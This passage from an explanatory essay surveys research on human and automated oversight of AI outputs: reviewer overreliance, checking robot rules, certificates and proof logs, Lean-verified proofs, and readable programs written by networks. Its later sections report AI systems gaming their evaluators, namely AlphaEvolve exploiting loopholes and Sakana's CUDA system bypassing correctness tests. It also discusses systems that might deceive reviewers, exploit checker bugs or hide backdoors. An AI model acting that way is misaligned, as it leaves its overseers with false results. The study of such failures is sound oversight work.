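*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) examined reliance more directly. Whether someone relies too much on a model depends on what they believed beforehand, so the study controlled for prior beliefs and compared people's decisions with the rational choice given the available information. Interpretable models sometimes led to overreliance. The amount also varied between models that the researchers would have considered equally interpretable, so a designer cannot predict it just by choosing a readable format. This was a workshop paper, but its results are consistent with those of the apartment experiments.

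### Checking rules for a robot

Judging a price means deciding about a single case, but someone responsible for a robot may have to decide whether its rules are safe in every situation they allow. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes behavior over time. In STL, $G_{[0,10]}$ means that a condition must hold at every step from 0 to 10, and $F_{[0,30]}$ means it must hold at least once between steps 0 and 30.

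Suppose a robot wins by reaching a flag within 30 steps, and loses if it comes within one space of an opponent. Its rules are

$$F_{[0,30]}(\text{at flag}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,10]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Many routes that obey these rules win the game. But the rules also allow the robot to run into an opponent at step 11, so they do not guarantee a win. Someone who pictures one good route and stops there will wrongly approve them.

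In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a similar task based on capture the flag. Thirteen said they were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After a tutorial, each person judged 30 combinations of a map and a set of rules. They could answer that the rules always led to a win, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any route.

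On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets in the experiment were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid rule sets but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for a single winning route instead of considering all the routes.

Unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low scores. The researchers presented some rules as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The rules were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols each. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (correlation 0.28). But the 13 who said they were familiar with formal methods were just as confident when wrong as when right, so an overseer could not use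 such reviewers' confidence to decide which of their judgments to double-check.

Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

A follow-up with the same short title, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people think harder about the rules. Its 55 participants each judged ten cases as either valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before answering. They needed three winning routes to approve a set of rules, or one losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked whether the routes obeyed the rules.

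| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who gave up, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier study, but guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The bias towards approval did not clearly recur.

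The routes people drew show that they can understand rules and still misjudge them. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules, so some people had misread them. But when the rules were faulty, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They could find three legal, winning routes and never notice that a losing one existed. One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

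### When machine-made rules teach people

Experiments on teaching have had better results. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

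*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experimental demonstration of the third level. The study used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The participants, 43 students with a good background in Prolog, worked on a problem about reactions in an invented chemistry. The problem had the same structure as the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent, but the students did not know this.

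Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. After seeing the rules the computer had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because students who saw the rules without taking the first test scored 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. The size of the gain is less certain, because some students may have declined to answer questions on the first test. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement was true, so guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points, more than the 1.76 they averaged.

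Understanding also varied with a program's complexity and with whether people could name it. In a separate experiment with 78 students, those who could give a program a correct name, such as "grandparent", answered more questions about it correctly. On the hardest program, which defined "ancestor" in terms of itself, students who named it correctly scored 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name scored 3.08. The name may not have caused the better score, since people who understand a program will find it easier to name. Telling students to think of a name first did not help.

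Explanations can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured this as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}}$$

where $C_{\text{explained}}$ is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation and $C_{\text{alone}}$ is the average for people who learned from examples alone. A negative value means that the explanation did harm. Participants learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which players claimed territories on islands. They chose moves in 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards. During training, one group saw explanations based on rules that a computer had learned.

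The researchers propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how hard the rules are to learn. If a learner builds $n$ rules from $m$ templates and $p$ basic concepts, with up to $j$ conditions in each rule, the number of possibilities is at most

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

With four templates, three concepts and two conditions, there are 108 possible versions of one rule and 11,664 possible versions of a pair of rules. Once the number of possible versions passes some limit, which depends on the people reading the explanation, the explanation will probably do harm.

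The other limit is how hard the rules are to apply. If applying a rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, the explanation should not help. One program's rule for winning in two moves was to find a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that prevents a win on the next turn. To use it, a player has to imagine every reply. Another program used the concept of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. Its rule was to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and the opponent with none, which a player can check by looking at the board.

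The experiments supported this account. People given explanations inside the window did significantly better than people who learned alone, and people given explanations outside it did significantly worse. But a designer would have to test readers to learn how many rules they can handle. A later study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people also benefited from learning concepts in order of increasing complexity.

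Researchers had written the templates for these explanations by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them instead. The explanations were meant to teach people how to find a faulty part in a circuit with as few tests as possible. With eight possible locations, the best test rules out four whatever the result, while testing a single location usually rules out only one.

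Three language models rated the new explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier studies, though two of the models had helped write the new ones. In the human trial, people who studied the new explanations did no better than people who learned alone. Short explanations by experts helped only learners who had started with higher scores. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and suspect that the model-written explanations were too complex for the task. Some highly rated explanations were wrong because they did not account for how the circuit was connected, and the researchers had to remove them by hand before the trial.

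*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do science. An important limitation of the teaching experiments for oversight is that people learned to apply a short rule the researchers knew was correct, so doing well required something close to simulating a model. Nobody asked the chemistry students to find a case where the rule failed, whereas people in the apartment and robot experiments had to look beyond what they were reading for something it had left out.

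### Using language models to rate readability

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed an automatic substitute called the LINT score. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a program and describes it in ordinary language.
2. Another copy of the model checks that the description avoids programming jargon, so that it cannot simply dictate the code.
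3. A third copy tries to rebuild the program from the description.
4. The researchers run the original and rebuilt programs and compare their behavior.

For $n$ programs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi')$$

where $\pi$ is an original program, $\pi'$ is its rebuilt version and $B$ measures how similarly they behave. The model makes five attempts to rebuild each program, and only the best one counts.

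Bashir and colleagues first tried ten programs for familiar tasks, such as sorting a list. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary versions but none of the deliberately unreadable ones, which came from winning entries in a contest for confusing code.

They then tested 20 computer-written programs for playing a strategy game. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. This agreement fell to 87% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each program, and to 73% when they added 23. The drop matters for evolved code because such code often contains parts that do nothing, as AlphaEvolve's program for the permutation problem did.

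In these tests, the score fell when code was deliberately made harder to read. No human readers took part, so the tests do not show that the score predicts human understanding. Bashir and colleagues caution that the model's knowledge may far exceed that of the intended readers, or may not cover the programming language. The 2025 circuit study gives another reason for doubt, because language models gave high ratings to explanations that did not help people.

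LINT is also weak evidence of whether a reader would notice a fault. If the description includes a program's mistake, the rebuilt program will repeat it and get a high score. The comparison can also miss real differences. In one of the researchers' examples, the original program gave top priority to training workers, while the rebuilt version placed it lower in its instructions. Both programs behaved identically in the tests because, at the start of the game, the player could not yet afford or carry out the competing actions. They might behave differently in a position where those actions were available.

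### Who reviews the code when AI writes it?

Even skilled reviewers can't catch errors in code they don't have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026 that number had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

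The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

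Human review also became less thorough. The share of changes with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, the median size of a change rose from 35 lines to 61.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes, rare failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The study did not plant errors, so it cannot show how many mistakes people or automated reviewers missed. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

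Some evidence suggests that reviewers took AI-written code seriously when they did look at it. Compared with similar changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to complete after the first human review. The company mostly kept up with the work by bypassing human reviewers.

### How overseeing a capable system would differ

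Someone overseeing a capable AI system would face many of the same difficulties. They would have to notice what a readable result leaves out, consider cases nobody has shown them, and avoid approving something just because it works in the examples they tried. But the experiments differ from that job in several ways.

Real systems are harder to review because they are larger. The apartment model had at most eight features, and the longest robot rules in either study had 97 symbols. By contrast, the software company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines during the study. Dividing a large system into well-described parts would help, but a reviewer would also have to check how the parts interact.

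Most participants had little relevant expertise. An engineer who has worked on a system for years would know which cases are unusual, and this kind of information helped people correct the apartment model. But experience in writing rules may not make someone good at finding cases where they fail. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for exceptions professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

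Overseers of an important system might have weeks to review it instead of minutes. More time should help if they use it to look for failures, though the robot experiment shows that people can spend twice as long on a task without doing much better. But a reviewer with a growing queue may have very little time for each item, as people did in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment.

Nobody in these experiments had trained the apartment model or the robot's rules to get past a reviewer, either. A capable system might learn to produce results that look convincing, because its training rewarded approval or because it was trying to hide something. Faults would probably also be rarer than in the robot study, where half of the rule sets were invalid. Reviewers who almost always see acceptable work could become even quicker to approve it.

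The best reason to expect better results outside the laboratory is that people could use tools. Participants had to look for losing routes themselves, but software could have searched a small grid for one and shown it to them. Hurley and colleagues propose similar software that finds routes that only just obey the rules and presents them for people to judge. Deciding whether a specific route is acceptable is much easier than imagining every route. For some properties, a machine-checked certificate could remove the need to search.

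## Which results can be checked without trusting the optimizer?

People may be able to check a result even if they have no time to read it or cannot follow it. A certificate is extra output that lets a simple, trusted program, called the checker, confirm a stated property of the result. The optimizer can be huge, buggy or even built to deceive, because a bad certificate should fail the check. People then have to trust only the checker and the statement it confirms.

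### Two colors or an odd cycle

Suppose a teacher wants to split a class between two rooms and keep every pair of rivals apart. The problem can be drawn as a diagram with a point for each pupil and a line between each pair of rivals. The task is then to color every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same color. An ordinary program outputs yes or no, and the teacher has to trust a "no".

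In *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn and Schweitzer describe programs that return evidence with each answer. For a "yes", the evidence is the coloring, and a checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colors. For a "no", the evidence is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so in a loop of five pupils, the first, third and fifth would all be red, but the fifth is a rival of the first. No valid coloring can therefore exist, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. The checker only has to confirm that the five lines are in the diagram and form a loop.

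This evidence takes very little computation to produce. The usual program colors one point red, its neighbors blue, their neighbors red, and so on. If it finds a line between two points of the same color, it traces its routes to both points back to the last point the routes share. The sections of the routes after that shared point, together with the line, form an odd cycle.

In lecture slides, Mehlhorn points out that the idea is much older than computers. One of his examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, in its extended form. For 30 and 42 it returns 6, along with the equation

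$$6 = 3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42$$

Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide the right side of the equation, and therefore 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. The user needs to understand this short argument as well as run the check, because otherwise they have to take the equation on trust too.

### Proof logs from SAT solvers

Harder problems need longer certificates. A SAT solver receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy them all. Engineers use these solvers to search hardware and software designs for faults, so a solver that wrongly reports "no solution" could let a faulty design pass. According to *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016), even some of the best solvers have had bugs, including during competitions.

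A "yes" comes with the values, which are easy to check. For a "no", the solver writes a proof log, a list of new conditions that each follow from earlier ones and end in a contradiction. Take these four conditions:

- $a$ or $b$
- $a$ or not $b$
- not $a$ or $b$
- not $a$ or not $b$

The log needs only one new condition, "$a$". To verify it, the checker supposes that $a$ is false. The first condition then forces $b$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, so $a$ must be true. With $a$ true, the third and fourth conditions contradict each other, so no solution exists. At each step the checker only works out what the conditions force, without guessing.

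Logs in a common format called DRAT list the new conditions but not the earlier ones they depend on. The checker has to work these out, which typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021). Another format, LRAT, includes the missing references as hints, and checking then takes negligible time. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT together with two checkers that were themselves proven correct. A fast, untrusted program can add the hints first, because the final checker rejects any that don't work.

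The time that proofs add varies widely. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) describes CVC4, a larger solver that passes parts of its work to a SAT solver. With ten minutes per problem, CVC4 solved 20,767 problems without proofs, but only 12,877 when it also had to produce and check proofs in the LRAT format. Most of the loss came from producing the proofs, not checking them. In about 270 cases a checker rejected the SAT solver's log, which left the answers unverified, though they may still have been right.

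Logs can also become too large to store. For parity conditions, which require an odd or even number of variables to be true, *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) found that DRAT logs grew with the square of the problem size. Some exceeded a disk limit of about 100 gigabytes, which stopped the solver. Logs in a format based on inequalities grew only in proportion to the problem size.

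*Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in a plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of a hexagon with none of the other points inside. To avoid storing large logs, the researchers sent each step to a verified checker while the solver was still running, which added little time. But the logs covered only the SAT problems, so they had to check separately that their simplifications were valid and that their cases covered the whole theorem.

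Showing that a candidate is the best possible requires a proof that nothing better exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added proof logs to a solver that looks for values that minimize the penalty for broken conditions. Logging slowed the typical problem by 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs typically took about 43 times as long as solving, which the researchers consider too slow for practical use, although they had not yet tried to speed it up.

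### From a program to a proof

A computer can check one of AlphaEvolve's constructions at any particular size, but only a proof can show that it works at every size. Georgiev and colleagues obtained such a proof for a problem about Kakeya sets, using a different AI system for each stage.

The problem takes place on a three-dimensional grid with $p$ positions along each dimension, where $p$ is a prime number. Arithmetic wraps around, as in the Nikodym problem, so $4+3=2$ when $p=5$. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that worked for many primes at once. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found a set with three parts. Let $S$ contain the numbers that are squares (0, 1 and 4 when $p=5$), and let $g=(p-1)/4$. The set consists of:

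1. every point $(x,y,z)$ for which $y+z+x^2+g$ and $y-z+x^2+g$ are both in $S$
2. every point $(0,y,z)$ for which $y+z^2$ is in $S$
3. every point $(0,y,0)$.

The first part handles all directions in which $x$ changes. A line of this kind consists of the points $(t,\ at+c,\ bt+d)$, where $a$ and $b$ fix the direction and $c$ and $d$ fix the position. With the right $c$ and $d$, the two expressions become

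$$\left(t+\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(t+\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

These are squares for every $t$, so the whole line is in the set. By the same argument, the second part covers every direction in the plane $x=0$ except one, which the third part covers.

Counting the points is harder because the parts overlap. When $p=5$, the first part has nine points for each of the five values of $x$, or 45 in total. Only eight points from the other two parts are new, so the set has 53 of the grid's 125 points. In general, its size is

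$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac{1}{8}$$

The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so this was a small improvement.

Deep Think derived the formula and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which made them more confident but could not rule out an error. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Once it accepts the proof, nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve, Deep Think or AlphaProof.

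In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of about $p^4/8 + 19p^3/32 + 11p^2/16$ points. Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, which explains why the remaining error grows like $p^{3/2}$ rather than a whole power of $p$. But the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and without an exact formula the researchers had no sizes to compare, so they checked the proof by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

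Checking can also be the slowest part of a search. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find small networks that could be combined with other researchers' theorems to prove general results about hard problems. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run 10,000 times faster, so the search could try much larger networks. The researchers then confirmed the final networks with the original, slow checker, so a mistake in the fast one could waste effort but could not lead to a false theorem.

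### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

AI systems could soon write much harder formal proofs than AlphaProof had. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

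About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. This is unsurprising, since Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof with a sign error. But as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), having Lean code does not show that a paper is right. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

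Even a statement with the right name can be wrong. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n \quad\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n\geq 3$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. People would notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. If the error had made the statement true but easier than the real theorem, the kernel would have accepted a proof of it.

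Some formal statements are too long to check with a quick reading. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of pages. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

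The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows what a thorough check involves. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, using an exported copy that could not run, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

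Earlier in the year, AI models were finding bugs in the Lean kernel, which checks proofs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He still supervised Claude in building con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

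De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this guarantee assumes ordinary set theory is consistent and doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version, written in a different language, Rust, reduces the risk from such bugs because the same one is unlikely to occur in both. Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, so it also matters that checkers with other origins accepted the proof.

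### A correct proof that nobody understands

Every step of the Riemann proof is explicit, and Lean's kernel has confirmed that each follows from those before it. Mathematicians still lack the kind of explanation they usually want for why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to others explaining the proof's new ideas.

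Someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true loses little. But the 17 million lines are much less helpful for using the same ideas elsewhere, or for judging whether a slightly different statement would still be true, than the Kakeya proofs that Georgiev and colleagues read by hand.

A written proof may not show what the accompanying formal proof establishes, because the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written one. A successful Lean check establishes the Lean statement, but it may not show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that translating ordinary language faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

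### When the check is weaker than the goal

The evaluators in most searches are much weaker than a proof checker, and optimizers find the difference. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was an evaluator that tested a requirement only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator looks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

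$$f(x)=x(x-0.1)$$

passes, because it is zero at the first two points and positive at the rest. Halfway between 0 and 0.1 it is −0.0025. If functions that dip below zero get better scores, a search will tend to find them. Another cause was scoring that relied on the unreliable answers of cheap language models.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced very large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved programs to make calculations run faster on graphics chips. People outside the company soon found that some of the fastest programs had bypassed the test of whether their answers were correct. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a weakness in the evaluation code.

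Readable code helped in the Sakana case, because outsiders could inspect the programs and run them again. But readability was not enough, since the company could have read the same code before the announcement. People had reason to check because the speedups looked too good to be true, and a more modest exploit might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe how they caught each loophole, so we can't tell from their work how much reading the code helped.

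When AlphaEvolve runs in search mode, the object it finds is easier to test than the programs are to read. For the function above, a finer grid would find the negative values, and an attempt to prove that the function is never negative would fail. A second evaluator that the search never uses can catch many such exploits, as the original checker could have done for Nagda and colleagues. It cannot catch a mistake that both evaluators share, such as failing to check a requirement that nobody wrote down.

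### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program does what people want. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

If a procedure could decide whether any given program sorts lists correctly, it could also be used to decide whether any given program $P$ finishes. Someone could write a new program that first runs $P$ and, if $P$ finishes, sorts its input by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly exactly when $P$ finishes, so checking the new program would reveal whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

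The theorem applies only to programs' behavior, so a procedure can still decide whether a program's text contains a loop or has fewer than a hundred lines. It also rules out only a procedure that works for every program, and people have verified many particular ones. Some languages are restricted enough for a tool to check everything written in them. MIPS's program for adding binary numbers, for example, fits in a table of 16 rows, so someone could check each row.

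An overseer can get around the theorem by asking the optimizer for a certificate, which is a proof that the program it supplies meets a stated requirement, and rejecting any program that arrives without one. The checker only has to follow the proof, which is far easier than deciding whether one exists. Some programs that meet the requirement will be rejected because nobody found a proof for them, but a sound checker will not accept a program that does not meet it.

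The effort of writing such proofs used to limit this approach to a few critical programs. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recounts that the engineers of seL4, a verified core for an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. AI is reducing the human effort. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

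Such a proof establishes only the property stated in the theorem. For example, a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original does not show how small the compressed file is or how long compression takes.

### Comments and the appearance of clarity

Running a program doesn't check its comments, because the computer ignores them. Suppose a programmer writes the comment "the list is in order at this point". If a later change makes this false, the program still runs and the comment stays. The programmer could instead write a test that stops the program whenever the list is out of order. This would catch the mistake on the inputs that people try, while a formal proof would cover all inputs. Langley notes that in ordinary programming languages such requirements end up, at best, as comments, and that growing teams lose track of them.

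The same applies to the descriptions that language models attach to evolved programs, as in Evolution of Heuristics. An English proof that accompanies a Lean proof is similar, because the Lean kernel checks only the Lean proof.

One might try to fix this by giving higher scores to descriptions that people or language models find clear. But if the raters cannot tell whether a description is true, the score rewards only its appearance. Suppose one description in a thousand is false but so well written that raters prefer it to any accurate one. Someone who asks for a single description will almost never get one of these. An optimizer that generates 10,000 and keeps the highest rated has a chance of

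$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

of returning a false one. More searching makes the outcome worse, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

The numbers are invented, but the language models that gave high ratings to faulty circuit explanations made this kind of mistake.

A better reward could score a description by how accurately raters can use it to predict what the program will do on new inputs. A fluent but false description would lose points whenever it led to a wrong prediction, but it could still score well if the chosen inputs never reached the part of the program it misdescribed.

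## Could oversight of capable AI rely on explicit structure?

A certificate covers one stated property of one result. But an AI agent that advises patients or runs a company makes thousands of decisions, and nobody could write down in advance what counts as a good one. Several researchers have proposed moving the decisions, or at least the predictions behind them, out of the opaque network and into something people can inspect.

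### An opaque model that writes a readable one

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues that a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but relying on a chess move requires either trusting the player or being good at chess. Much of what people want from AI is like chess, so they have to check every output or find reasons to trust either the network or the training that produced it. Skalse suggests instead having the network write a readable program that chooses the moves, so that people need to trust only the program.

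Skalse's main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and then try to provoke it into doing so, but they cannot try every input. Skalse would have the model write an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions through explicit rules, and let that program advise patients. People might then be able to verify that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy. He thought GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little direction.

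The proof could be very simple. Suppose every recommendation has to come from a table of 2,000 approved treatments. A checker would confirm that the program has no other way to produce a recommendation and that no treatment in the table is homeopathic. The conclusion would hold for every patient, even if the rules for choosing among treatments were bad. Similar proofs could show that the program never exceeds the maximum dose for a patient's recorded weight and never prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy.

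None of this shows that the advice is good. A program that tells every patient to rest would pass all these checks, and it could kill someone with appendicitis. Proving that the advice is good would require a formal statement of the best treatment for every patient, which medicine does not have, so researchers would have to compare the program's advice with what happens to patients, as they would for a network. The program also needs its input in a fixed form. If a language model fills in that form from a patient's own words, one misreading can make the program recommend the wrong treatment, even if its rules are flawless.

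### Does interpretability imply readable programs?

Skalse does not know whether a readable program could do the job of a chief executive, but he argues that if no such program exists, mechanistic interpretability will also fail on a network that does the job. By the same argument, if interpretability can fully succeed, readable programs exist for every important task people might give to AI.

This follows if interpretability means a complete account of a network, precise enough to predict its outputs. Someone could write that account down as code, as MIPS did for a network that adds binary numbers. One of Skalse's readers went further and argued that Skalse's task cannot be harder than interpretability. Interpretability has to explain a particular network, while Skalse's proposal can use any readable system that does the same task, so anyone who can fully explain the network can also produce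 such a system.

The argument does not work for weaker kinds of interpretability. Researchers might learn to recognize when a network represents its situation as a test without being able to reproduce anything else it does. Much current work has moved toward such partial knowledge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's team turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems on which it can measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. Neither team has shown that a complete account of a network is impossible, but their methods could succeed without one. That success would not show that readable programs exist for the same tasks.

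Even if a suitable program exists, someone has to find it, and MIPS failed on 30 of 62 small tasks. A program can also be hard to understand as a whole even if each part is readable. A person can follow each arithmetic operation in a neural network, but not what millions of them do together.

### Messy behavior and edge cases

Some of Skalse's critics think intelligence may be too messy to capture in readable programs. The examples of intelligence we have, brains and neural networks, are large systems shaped by learning, and none are expert systems. A strong chess player may need to value an odd-looking feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win.

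Skalse replied that such a rule is acceptable as long as people understand the rule itself. People often give each other advice like "start a maze from the end" without a deeper justification. He also expects readable programs to handle most problems on which people can explain their reasoning. His reply is convincing for a few dozen rules. With 100,000 rules, a reader could understand each one and still not know which would apply together in an unusual case. People in the capture-the-flag experiments had trouble with rule sets of fewer than 100 symbols.

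Another objection is that hand-written rules break on edge cases. A rule that counts "bad" as a sign of a negative review will misclassify "not bad at all", and a rule that fixes this will fail on something else. One critic asked for a hard task on which an expert system beats a small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. Skalse had no example, but he argued that the main problem with expert systems was the labor of building them. IBM's Watson, which he considers very impressive, took a large team four years to build. A fleet of language models could put the equivalent of 1,000 years of work into a program over a weekend.

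That labor has become much cheaper, so the argument about cost looks stronger than it did, but it does not fully answer the objection. Extra work removes an edge case only if someone notices it, and each added exception makes the rules longer. A program that covered nearly all the cases might be as hard to review as the network it replaced.

### Programs with opaque parts

Skalse and several of his critics expect practical systems to combine readable and opaque parts. A chess program could use an ordinary search through possible moves and a network only to score positions. Language models could write 1,000 short functions that detect features, such as whether three pawns stand in front of the king. If the scoring network took the outputs of these functions as inputs, it might be smaller, leaving less for people to interpret.

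What people can prove about such a system depends on what the opaque part controls. In the medical example, a network could choose among the 2,000 treatments without weakening the proof about homeopathy, because it could not add an entry to the table. If the network could also write free text to the patient, the proof would no longer cover everything the patient was told. In either case, explaining why a choice was good or bad would be as hard as before.

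Critics also asked how people could trust the network that writes the program. Skalse answers that they do not need to trust it if they can check the program independently. He concedes that, in practice, people must at least be able to get the network to write code without undetectable backdoors. He thinks this is much easier than making an autonomous agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that does not require the network to have lasting goals of its own.

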